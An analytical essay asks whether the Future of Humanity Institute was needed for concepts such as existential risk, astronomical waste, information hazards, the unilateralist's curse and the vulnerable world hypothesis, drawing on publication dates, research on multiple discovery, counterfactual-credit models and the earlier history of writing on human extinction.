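# Would the existential-risk concepts of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute have emerged without it?

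## The institute, its concepts and when each was published

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that opened in November 2005 and closed on 16 April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it and was its only director. Its staff came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics. They studied which disasters could end humanity's future, how much that future might contain, and how to reason about events that nobody has yet observed.

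People who write about those questions tend to trace several of their terms to the institute. The best known is "existential risk", a concept Bostrom published in 2002, three years before the institute was founded. The subtitle of a history by the journalist Tom Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, nevertheless credits the centre with having "brought us the concept of existential risk". It is harder to work out whether Bostrom's later ideas depended on FHI, and whether any of them would have spread as widely without it.

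### Martin's gift and the size of the institute

The money came from James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist. Bostrom had met Martin in the early 2000s, and another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told him that Martin meant to pay for research about the future at Oxford. According to Ough, Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. In institute lore, the two men also sat side by side at a donors' dinner, though the details are hazy. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it was enough to employ a few people for three years.

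Probably no one but Martin would have paid for the institute. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, writes in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. It is easy to imagine Martin not making his gift to Oxford, and without it Bostrom would probably have had no institute there, at least not in 2005.

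In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director. Its initial grant and extensions came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Much of the early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, which the European Union funded, and Sandberg recalls that staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". They also felt bound to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. The researchers had no teaching duties, but for some years they were not free to work on whatever they liked, which matters when judging how much credit the institute deserves for its concepts.

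That changed after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, became a bestseller. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the staff reached about 40 just before the pandemic. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute never spent a large part of the 2018 grant.

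Two of the concepts appeared before FHI existed. Bostrom and his colleagues had worked out two more by 2013, before the bestseller and the large grants. Only one dates from the years when FHI had about 40 staff. The expansion after 2014 can therefore have contributed little to originating most of these ideas, though it may have done a good deal to spread them.

### Five concepts and their dates

*Existential risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an *existential risk* as a threat that could end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, and classifies the ways this might happen. *Astronomical waste* is the value lost while the resources of the reachable universe go unused, and by extension the value lost if humanity never uses them. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2009) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information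 that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013) describes and models the tendency for an action to go ahead more often than is best when any one of several well-meaning agents can take it on behalf of the whole group. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) sets out the hypothesis that at some level of technology civilization is almost certain to be devastated unless its governance becomes very different from today's.

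| Concept | Earliest dated version | Main publication | Bostrom's post at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk and its typology | 2001, first version | March 2002, *Journal of Evolution and Technology*; revised treatment 2013, *Global Policy* | Yale in 2002; FHI in 2013 |
| Astronomical waste | 2003 | 2003, *Utilitas* | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, before FHI |
| Information hazards | 2009, draft 1.11 | 2011, *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* | FHI |
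| Unilateralist's curse | 2012, in preparation; 2013, working paper | January 2016, *Social Epistemology* | FHI |
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | 2018, working paper | 2019, *Global Policy* | FHI |

Bostrom was almost certainly at Yale when he was first writing about existential risks in 2001, although Ough places him at Oxford. In the journal's version of the 2002 paper, Bostrom gave his address as Yale's philosophy department, and Oxford's own repository has a note to the same effect. The volunteer-written Timelines Wiki, in its *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, also has him lecturing at Yale from 2000 to 2002 and holding a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford from 2003 to 2005. The copy of the paper now on Bostrom's website gives his affiliation as Oxford University, so readers could easily assume that Oxford was involved in it.

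Address lines can also leave out FHI when the author worked there. The 2009 draft of Bostrom's paper on information hazards has the institute's name under the title, but the copy of the published version lists only the Faculty of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School, through which Martin's money reached FHI. Bostrom was running the institute when both versions appeared.

The gaps between draft and publication matter more. The journal received Bostrom and colleagues' article on the unilateralist's curse in November 2014 and published it online in January 2016. But the name was in use at FHI by 2012. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, a technical report by the FHI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2012), proved an additional result about the problem and cited the main paper as still in preparation. Any check on whether somebody outside Oxford had the idea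 first, or had it independently soon afterwards, should therefore compare dates with 2012 or 2013, not 2016. The same caution applies on a smaller scale to information hazards, which were public two years before the journal publication, and to the vulnerable world hypothesis. Xiaohu Zhu's Chinese translation of the latter, Bostrom (2018), *弱势世界假设*, follows version 3.15 of a working paper, so the text had evidently been through many drafts by then.

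Bostrom wrote four of the five founding papers alone and the other, on the unilateralist's curse, with Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas. An institute of up to 40 people is thus getting credit for ideas that came, at least on paper, very largely from its director. Authorship is an imperfect record of who thought of what, and by every account people at FHI talked to each other a great deal. Still, anyone who credits the institute with these particular concepts needs some reason to think that those conversations made a difference to the ideas.

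### What the institute claimed for itself

FHI's final report is the fullest statement of what its members thought they had achieved, but it is inconsistent about which concepts were invented there. Near the end, Sandberg marvels at how many basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" have since become almost commonplace. His examples include existential risks, astronomical waste, information hazards and the unilateralist's curse. Yet some thirty pages earlier he calls the 2003 paper on astronomical waste "pre-FHI", and he traces the study of existential risk to Bostrom's early papers, citing the one from 2002. Differential technological development, roughly the policy of hurrying protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, is also on the list and also predates FHI, since Sandberg writes in a footnote that Bostrom introduced it in the 2002 paper.

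The list also omits the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is odd because Bostrom developed it at the institute, under the institute's name, when FHI was at its peak. Judging by dates alone, FHI has as strong a claim to it as to any other concept. Sandberg discusses it elsewhere as a widely debated proposal of Bostrom's. The most likely explanation is that he wrote the list quickly and from memory, as a tribute rather than a finding. He warns at the start that his account will be neither unbiased nor complete, and he introduces the examples only as concepts "perhaps worth mentioning".

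A more charitable reading takes "invented at FHI" as shorthand for "invented by the people who became FHI". The institute had long treated its director's earlier work as part of its own story. It featured the 2003 paper among its publications, according to Timelines Wiki, and the memorial website that replaced its old one lists both the 2002 and 2003 papers under "Key FHI Papers", though it marks each "(pre-FHI)". FHI also describes its role more modestly there, as having been "involved in the germination" of existential risk, information hazards, the unilateralist's curse and other ideas. Sandberg's statement is defensible on the charitable reading, but it is then a statement about Bostrom. Taken literally, it is false of existential risk and astronomical waste. Neither reading supports the view that those two ideas needed the institute.

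Sandberg also credits people outside FHI. For many of its topics, he writes, the institute "was not the only early actor", and many of its outside associates contributed "the lion's share of field building". He counts among FHI's chief roles that of a stable home where researchers in young fields could visit and talk. This concedes less about the five concepts than it first seems to, because building a field means recruiting people, raising money and setting research agendas. Others may have done most of that for existential risk while Bostrom alone supplied the term and the definition. But an idea could also have been circulating among those associates before anyone at Oxford named it. The concession does not show which of these happened, and the answer may well differ from one concept to another.

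### Three questions about a world without FHI

People who ask whether these ideas would exist without FHI usually mean one of three different questions, and evidence that helps answer one is often irrelevant to another. The date of the 2002 paper proves that the concept of existential risk was invented without the institute, but not that it would have spread without it. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted the FHI philosopher Toby Ord in a 2021 speech to the United Nations. That is good evidence of the institute's reach, but no evidence of where its ideas began. The three questions are therefore answered separately below.

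In the first scenario, Martin gives his money to something else and Bostrom carries on without an institute. Bostrom had already published the 2002 and 2003 papers, so the origin of existential risk and astronomical waste would be unaffected. But his fellowship ended in 2005, and he would have needed an academic job. It is uncertain whether he would have written the other three papers, or the 2013 revision, while teaching undergraduates and satisfying a department. The unilateralist's curse seems the least likely to have been written, because Bostrom had hired one of his co-authors, Sandberg. However, Ough notes that both men had belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists (people who hope to improve human biology radically by technology), so they had a connection that did not depend on Oxford.

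Removing Bostrom from history is a much larger change than removing only the institute. He wrote all five papers, and the institute very probably wouldn't have existed without him, since he persuaded the university that Martin's gift should pay for it. The question then is about multiple discovery, in which two or more people reach the same idea independently. Did anyone else have these concepts, or were others close enough to reach them within a few years? The institute's own records don't help much with this, so the evidence has to come from what other people were writing at the time and earlier.

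In the remaining case, the same people do the same work without Oxford's name. Their arguments would be the same, but different people might read and cite their papers or invite them to speak. It is hard to isolate the effect of Oxford's name, because all five papers came from well-known institutions, including the 2002 paper, which had Yale's name on it. In 2005 a group outside Oxford would also have needed another donor, because Martin made his gift to the university and not to Bostrom. By FHI's last years, Oxford was no longer needed to secure funding. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund such research directly, and in 2021 FHI's largest team, which worked on the governance of artificial intelligence, left the university and became an independent organisation.

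## How to estimate what the originator of an idea added

Nobody can observe a world in which Martin funded something else or Bostrom never took up the subject. Estimating counterfactual credit (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a contributor) therefore requires guessing who else might have had the idea, and how soon. The guess is easier to make and check when each part of an idea is considered separately.

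### Thought, name, exact statement and uptake

Before an idea comes into general use, someone has to think of it, name it, and state it precisely enough for others to apply and criticize it. Then others have to adopt it. A different person may be responsible for each step, and the precise statement may come years after the idea.

The branching process, a mathematical model of how a population or a family surname grows or dies out, was discovered several times. *Re-inventing Willis*, a paper about models that scientists keep rediscovering, traces it to Bienaymé and Cournot in the 1840s. Galton and Watson rediscovered it in the 1870s, as did Fisher, Erlang and several others in the twentieth century. Mathematicians usually call it the Galton–Watson process. The paper quotes Stigler's law, "No scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer", which is an exaggeration but a useful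 warning against treating a name as proof of origin.

Publishing an idea doesn't guarantee that others will take it up. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that new ideas have often gone unnoticed in print until somebody uncovered them or thought of them again. Merton therefore saw some use in duplicate discoveries, since other scientists are more likely to notice an idea that several people publish.

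An old book containing the thought behind one of Bostrom's concepts would show that someone had the idea earlier, but not that its author had a usable definition or that anyone would have acted on it. Similarly, Bostrom's coining of a term is weak evidence that nobody else had noticed what it refers to.

### How much sooner the idea arrived

If the originator had not had the idea, somebody else might well have had it later. Let F(t) be the chance that someone else would have produced it within t years, and let v(t) be the value of having it in year t (a negative number if the idea does harm). The originator's expected credit is then

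credit = ∫ v(t) (1 − F(t)) dt, from t = 0 onwards.

The originator gets credit for each year's value in proportion to the chance that nobody else would have found the idea by then. The simplest assumption is that others would find it at a constant annual rate, λ. The chance that nobody else would have found it after t years is then e^(−λt), and the expected delay, which is the area under that curve, is 1/λ years. If the idea is worth the same amount v every year, the originator's credit is v/λ.

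Suppose, using invented numbers, that three other groups might have had the idea, each at a rate of 0.05 a year. If they are independent of the originator and of each other, their rates add up to 0.15 and the expected delay without the originator is 6.7 years. But if two of the groups exist only because the originator trained their founders or raised their money, only one group would remain without the originator, and the expected delay would be 20 years. The chance that the world would still lack the idea after two decades rises from 5% to 37%.

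The answer therefore depends on how independent the other people close to an idea were, not just on how many there were. An online forum such as LessWrong is a backup for FHI only to the extent that it would have existed, with the same interests, if FHI had never opened. The answer also depends on whether one imagines a world without FHI or a world without Bostrom, since a group that owed its existence to Bostrom personally, but not to the institute, is a backup only in the first case.

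Groups can also fail together without depending on the originator, for example because they all read the same authors and share the same blind spots. Suppose the groups' rates are equally likely to be all 0.09 or all 0.01. The average rate is still 0.05, but the expected delay is now the average of 3.7 and 33.3 years, which is 18.5 years. If each group's rate were high or low independently of the others', the expected delay would be only about 10 years.

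When an idea is useful can matter as much as the rate at which others would find it. Suppose an idea is valuable only during the ten years after it first appears, perhaps because people are choosing a new field's priorities then. Without the originator, the expected loss is 5.2 of those years with three independent groups and 7.9 with one. These figures are much closer together than the expected delays of 6.7 and 20 years, and in both cases the originator is responsible for more than half of the value.

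### How often people reach the same idea independently

Sociologists have collected cases of multiple discovery for about a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, and argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, critics objected that the list was imprecise about what counts as the same invention. Merton assembled 264 cases for a 1961 paper and went further. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, Merton held that multiple discovery is the rule, and that when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is usually because that person got there before the others.

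Two years later, Merton was more careful, writing that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions. These were still poorly identified, he wrote, because historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others worked on it without success. If only a few people are working on a problem, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable".

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that a list of duplicate discoveries proves little. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, he reports that a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare and independent events produce, predicts almost all the variation in how many people made each discovery on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's. The same distribution implies that some possible discoveries were never made. For example, if each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, then 37% have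 none, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more. Over 40% of the discoveries made would then be multiples, even though more than a third of the possible ones would never be made. In a later test on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, Simonton found most support for chance, less for the spirit of the age and least for individual genius.

A rate is more useful than a list, and several researchers have tried to measure one. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, brings their results together:

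- Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 1.2% said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.
- Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit finished protein structures confidentially before publication, so that rival teams are visible even when one of them is beaten into print. They found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins.
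- Painter and colleagues looked for new technical terms in evolutionary medicine. More than one paper introduced the same term in the same year in 197 of 3,488 cases, or 5.6%, though Clancy thinks this too high because some authors published twice.
- Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted 1,329 American patent disputes over who had invented something first, against some 6.3 million successful applications. That is about 0.02%.

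Michaël Bikard has automated the search for what he calls idea twins. His algorithm found 10,927 pairs of papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, that later authors often cite together in the same brackets. Many had appeared back to back in one issue of a journal. His list is far longer and more uniform than the older ones, but Clancy notes that it is hard to derive a rate from it, because the algorithm detects only papers that have enough citations and whose citing papers are available in full.

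Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2–3% chance of being rediscovered each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will publish it in the next 20 years. In the speed-up model, the expected delay is 33 to 50 years. If the 2–3% risk is instead spread over a two-year project, the annual rate halves and the chance that nobody else will publish rises to 74–82%. So for most papers, probably nobody else would have published the idea within 20 years. Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because more people are pursuing them. Hill and Stein found that the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. At a rediscovery rate of 10% a year, the chance that nobody else finds the idea within 20 years is only 12%.

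Clancy concludes that the fragile ideas are those whose importance people recognise only in retrospect. I think existential risk in 2002 was more like these ideas than like the structure of a famous protein. Few academics then stood to gain from working on it, and FHI's difficulty appealing to academic funders suggests that this had not changed much by 2005.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, are more confident that others would have made the same breakthroughs. They studied 12,564 influential papers that had displaced their own most-cited reference, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same reference as versions of the same breakthrough. The number of versions followed a long-tailed distribution, with a few very large clusters that a Poisson model would not predict. Merton's and Simonton's lists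 had the same shape. Li and colleagues infer from this that breakthroughs are inevitable.

That doesn't follow, because their sample consists of breakthroughs that happened and so contains no information about those that never did. One of their main examples, which pairs Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA with Franklin and Gosling's, is also a poor example of independence, since Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray data. The long tail does suggest that the rate of rediscovery varies enormously between ideas, in which case an average rate is a poor guide to any particular concept.

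People who learn that an idea exists stop looking for it, so it would prove very little if no one later developed Bostrom's concepts independently. The most informative evidence is what others wrote before he published, or before they could have heard of his work.

### Communities cut off from each other, and fields that lose a leader

War and politics have occasionally kept researchers from learning of each other's discoveries. Clancy describes work by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, when scientists' citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85% as a share of the total. The titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year, which one would not expect if both sides were making the same discoveries in parallel. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned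 that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Separate communities of very able people can evidently miss each other's ideas for decades, although the most important ideas may have spread between them or been discovered more than once.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared 3,076 of these scientists' subfields with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, so the rise made up for the fall within five years. The additional papers drew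 on a different literature and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

These scientists had already shaped their fields when they died, and the newcomers could read everything they had written, so the study does not show that leaders are dispensable. It is a better guide to what might have happened if FHI had closed in 2010 than to what might have happened if Bostrom had never written about extinction. The newcomers also took the subfields in new directions, so they did not necessarily supply the ideas that the stars would have had.

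Azoulay and colleagues also found signs that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a luminary. An originator may therefore deter rivals who would otherwise have developed the idea, and judging those rivals by what they published would underestimate what they could have done. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where people collaborate differently, which clearly includes philosophy, where most people write alone.

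### Whether the results carry over to philosophical concepts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from science and technology, much of it from biology. A protein has a definite structure, so a second team that works it out will either get the same answer or be wrong. No similar fact required anyone to define "existential risk" as Bostrom did. Another author might have sorted disasters by the number of deaths, or counted only extinction, and no experiment could have shown that choice to be wrong. The rate at which exact statements are rediscovered is probably lower in philosophy than in biology, and near misses are probably more common.

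The chance that someone else would have had the basic idea could easily be higher. It requires no laboratory, and anyone who has read about nuclear weapons can wonder what would be lost if humanity ended. Very many people could have the idea, even if few of them have a professional reason to write it up.

Some concepts are determined partly by the problem and partly by the originator's choices. Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing soon afterwards each proved that no mechanical procedure can decide every question of logic. The mathematics led both to the same theorem, but nothing in it required Turing's imagined machine reading symbols from a tape. Li and colleagues themselves acknowledge that Church's framework could have become the dominant one. The unilateralist's curse is partly of this sort, since it contains a calculation with one correct answer for anyone who sets up the same problem.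 The problem determines much less of the definition of existential risk.

Simonton studied philosophers directly, using a sample of 2,012 Western thinkers from 580 BC to AD 1900. Their eminence depended partly on how well their beliefs represented or anticipated those of their age, and partly on how broad, extreme and consistent those beliefs were. This is evidence about fame, and so about uptake, but not about how often two philosophers had the same idea. I know of no good estimate of that. The scientific rates are best treated as a range of guesses, from 2–3% for an ordinary paper to 10% or more for an obviously important problem.

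Merton's account of genius suggests also adjusting the estimate for how many ideas the person originated. He held that a great scientist is equivalent to a considerable number of lesser ones, because others would eventually have made each of the discoveries, but no one else would have made them all. If each of Bostrom's five concepts had an independent 80% chance of appearing elsewhere within 20 years, the chance of all five appearing would be only 33%.

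### Whether the originator's effect fades

In the simple model, the originator gets no further credit after the date when somebody else would have had the idea. Toby Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity over time as a curve, so that the value of changing the future is the area between the original curve and the altered one. The speed-up integral is also an area between two curves, and people disagree about how soon those curves meet again.

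In an online discussion, Ord gave the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who brought electricity and magnetism into one theory. Without Maxwell, Ord wrote, someone else would probably have made the same discoveries later, which would have delayed the discoveries that build on them. Ord doubted that Maxwell's effect would reach zero until people had discovered practically everything that follows from electromagnetism, though it might well shrink before then. He also said he would like more empirical work on such lasting effects. A commenter objected to the remark about Maxwell, asking why the counterfactual effect would not fall to practically nothing after a few decades or centuries.

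The commenter's and Ord's positions are closer than they look. Suppose that losing the originator delays the idea, and everything built on it, by D years. In year t, the world then gets a value of v(t − D) instead of v(t). This yearly loss continues while v is growing and ends after v levels off at some final value V. The total loss is D × V. So the commenter is right that the yearly effect eventually disappears, and Ord is right that this may take a very long time. The total can be far larger than the idea's early value suggests, because a delay of 6.7 years loses the equivalent of 6.7 years of value at the final level. Ord also accepts that the total does not keep growing for as long as humanity lasts.

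How much an originator added depends largely on whether later work has to wait for the idea. Physicists could hardly have designed radio without some theory of electromagnetism, but a government can prepare for pandemics without the term "existential risk". When later workers can make progress another way, they catch up and the originator's effect fades quickly.

The originator's effect might also never fade. A rediscoverer could define a concept differently and send the people who use it in another direction, as newcomers did in the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied. And if an idea helped to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have come during the delay before rediscovery, the two curves would never meet again. This possibility gives ideas about human extinction an unusually large potential value, but anyone claiming that value would have to show that such a catastrophe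 was likely in those years and that the idea would have averted it.

### Dividing credit among several contributors

Even a perfect estimate of counterfactual impact would not tell us how to divide credit for an achievement. In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere (2019) defines an agent's counterfactual impact as the value of the world minus its value without that agent, and argues that this measure misleads when several people contribute. If an author and a funder are both indispensable to an idea worth 100 units, each has a counterfactual impact of 100, so their impacts add up to twice the idea's value. If either of two authors would have produced the idea alone, each has an impact of zero, so neither gets credit for it.

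Sempere prefers Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add when contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining. In both of the cases above, each contributor gets 50. *Shapley values*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who want to do good efficiently), gives the main attractions: the shares always add up to the total, and contributors who add the same amount get the same credit.

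In another invented example, an author alone would have produced work worth 60 units, and an institute that is worth nothing without the author raises the total to 100. The counterfactual credits are 100 for the author and 40 for the institute, which add up to 140. The Shapley value averages what each adds over the two possible orders. The author adds 60 when counted first and 100 when counted second, so the author's Shapley value is 80. The institute adds nothing when counted first and 40 when counted second, so its Shapley value is 20.

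A post on the same forum, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, goes too far, at least for decisions, in calling the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations in which people cooperate. Suppose a donor can fund either a project that saves three lives, which another donor is 99.9% certain to fund anyway, or a project that saves one life and has no other backer. A naive Shapley calculation credits the donor with half of the three lives and so favours the first project, even though funding the second does far more good. The plain counterfactual is likewise the right measure for judging whether FHI's concepts would have emerged without it, while Shapley values are better suited to sharing out praise afterwards.

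Even then, the shares depend on how one counts the contributors. In the last example, suppose that the institute also needed a particular philanthropist, so that the extra 40 units require all three parties. The author's share falls from 80 to 73.3, while the institute and the philanthropist get 13.3 each, for a combined 26.7 compared with the institute's original 20. The shares change only because the institute and its funder are now counted separately, since the work itself is the same.

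## Existential risk and astronomical waste, both published before the institute opened

Bostrom's 2002 paper defined a class of disasters, and his 2003 paper argued that anyone who wants the future to contain as many good lives as possible should put preventing those disasters ahead of almost everything else. Bostrom wrote both without FHI, but it is less obvious whether anyone else would have written them, or how much of the current meaning of "existential risk" comes from the institute's later work.

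### The grid and the four classes

Bostrom began by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. The scope of a risk is personal, local or global. Its intensity is endurable if the people affected can recover or find ways to cope. It is terminal if it kills them, or cripples them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they want. That makes six boxes, and Bostrom filled five of them with familiar examples:

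| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A terminal outcome need not involve death. It could be a life sentence for one person or permanent enslavement for a whole people. Bostrom applied the same idea to the species, so his definition covers lost potential as well as extinction. A Nazi-style empire that ruled for ten years and then fell would be horrific, but Bostrom would class it as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

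A risk can also be existential even if the disaster turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That was impossible, but nobody knew it for certain at the time, and Bostrom counts the test as the first existential risk that people created.

He then divided existential disasters into four classes, taking their names from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending in a whimper and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

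- A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that makes intelligent life extinct. At the top of Bostrom's list was someone releasing microscopic self-replicating robots that eat the biosphere. Nuclear war came second.
- A crunch leaves people alive but permanently stuck. For example, a civilization that collapsed after using up the easily mined coal and oil might never manage to rebuild its technology.
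- A shriek is a future in which technology succeeds but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. The first person to transfer their mind to a computer might improve it so quickly that they took over the world, prevented anyone else from following, and arranged the future to suit themselves.
- A whimper is a slow and irreversible loss of the things people value, after civilization has reached an advanced stage. This could happen through competition, if beings that spend nothing on play or other unproductive pleasures gradually displace those that do.

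Bostrom defined three of the four classes in terms of "posthumanity", meaning a society of people whom technology has made far more intelligent and longer-lived. A world in which everyone lived contentedly with today's technology until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable would therefore be a crunch. Bostrom accepted this and listed "technological arrest" among the crunches. He drew the boundary there because he already thought that humanity's future should be much more than a longer version of its present. A geologist or a historian of nuclear weapons would have had little reason to do the same, which matters when considering who else might have had the idea.

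Bostrom also proposes a rule of thumb in the paper, "Maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He thought it would be a mistake to put the chance of such a disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion and gave no time frame. He wrote that even a 1% chance would justify far more research than anyone was doing.

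### From Palo Alto to the journal

Bostrom presented an early version of the paper in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit. On 12 May he told the Extropians' mailing list that he had a "presentable version" and would give the paper again at a conference in Berlin. He signed the message from Yale's philosophy department. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a transhumanist online journal, published the paper in March 2002.

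The abstract in that message contains both halves of the definition, so the central idea was complete more than four years before FHI opened.

Bostrom discussed the idea with others as he developed it. He thanked the philosopher John Leslie, the economist Robin Hanson, the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the audience in Palo Alto for comments. He also mentioned discussions with Peter Singer and with Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose article in *Wired* had recently caused a controversy about dangerous technologies. Bostrom was already having the kind of conversation by email and at conferences that FHI was later supposed to provide. Sandberg lists both Hanson and Ćirković among the institute's later associates, so FHI was partly a home for an existing circle.

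### What earlier writers on extinction had said

The idea that humanity might die out is much older than any of these people. *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the Hear This Idea podcast's summary of Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, traces its slow development. Moynihan argues that for most of Western history, people assumed that value could not disappear from the universe. Some thought God would not allow it, and others thought every art and science had already perished and returned countless times. Religious visions of the end of the world differed from extinction because they gave the end a purpose and usually had conscious life continuing elsewhere. From the eighteenth century onwards, fossils of vanished species and a mathematical theory of probability let people think of human extinction as a pointless accident with some chance of happening.

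The moral argument against extinction followed. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that ending the human species through a universal refusal to have children would be, for a utilitarian, "the greatest of conceivable crimes". In 1973 the astronomer Ernst Öpik weighed the peaceful existence of one generation against thousands of future generations who would never be born. In Moynihan's history, the idea of extinction looks like the work of a great many people over two centuries, even though he was working with FHI around the time of the book, which might have inclined him to exaggerate the institute's originality.

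Nuclear weapons made the subject urgent. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and intellectuals published a manifesto asking whether people would renounce war or put an end to the human race. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from the further loss of all future generations. Schell also argued that, once people know a nuclear war might cause extinction, they have no right to take that risk. His book already contained much of the moral case that Bostrom would later make, although it addressed only one cause of extinction.

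Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) surveyed a range of dangers and discussed the ethics of extinction, and Bostrom referred readers to it for a fuller account of several of his bangs. By 2000 even *Discover* magazine had published an article on twenty ways the world could end. Lists of threats and the claim that extinction would be uniquely bad both existed before 2002.

Bostrom's new step was to group extinction with permanent loss of potential. Cold War writers had come close to this, because they often asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", that is, to live under communism or die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986), in an essay on nuclear deterrence, complained that the question left out future generations, who might be the most important people affected. Participants in that debate considered both extinction and lasting tyranny, but they treated them as rival dangers and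 had to decide how much of one to risk to avoid the other. Bostrom treated them as two instances of the same loss, since in either case humanity would never achieve most of what it could have.

Two books that came soon after his paper give some idea of what would have been written without it. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the chance that civilization would collapse by 2100 at 50%. Such a collapse might not be permanent, so Rees was estimating something different from existential risk. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, published *Catastrophe* in 2004. Rendall reports that Posner "very conservatively" valued the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. That is about $100,000 for each person then alive, so it includes little, if any, value for future generations.

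Bostrom's paper was already public when these books appeared, so their dates don't prove that Rees and Posner worked independently of him. But neither of them needed his definition for their work. Leslie's book was also already in print, so general surveys of catastrophic threats would very likely have existed by 2004 even if Bostrom had never written about the subject. It is much less likely that one of them would have put contented stagnation in the same category as nuclear annihilation.

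### How the definition changed at the institute

FHI's first large contribution to the subject was *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom edited with Ćirković. It also corrected a flaw in the 2002 grid. Torres (2015) explains in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that ageing looks existential on that grid because it affects people everywhere and kills them, which makes it both global and terminal, even though new people are born and the species survives. The 2008 version therefore added a level of scope, "transgenerational", for risks that affect all the generations that could ever exist, and reserved the term "existential" for terminal risks at that level.

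Torres thinks the fix was itself flawed because it mixed the number of people a disaster affects at one moment with the number of generations it affects. A heritable mutation, for example, may affect only one person at a time but continue to affect that person's descendants for centuries. Torres would therefore measure the two separately. This is a sensible improvement, but a careful reader anywhere could have suggested something like it.

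The book's broader subject was probably more important than its grid. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover, so an expert on volcanoes or pandemics could contribute without having any opinion about posthumanity. Sandberg counts the book and a conference held the same year among the main achievements of FHI's early period, because they brought together people who had been working separately.

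In 2013 Bostrom revised the definition. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) quotes the new wording, which defines an existential catastrophe as either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth or a drastic and lasting loss of its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes extinction after humanity has lived out its full span, and "desirable" excludes losing the potential for a terrible future.

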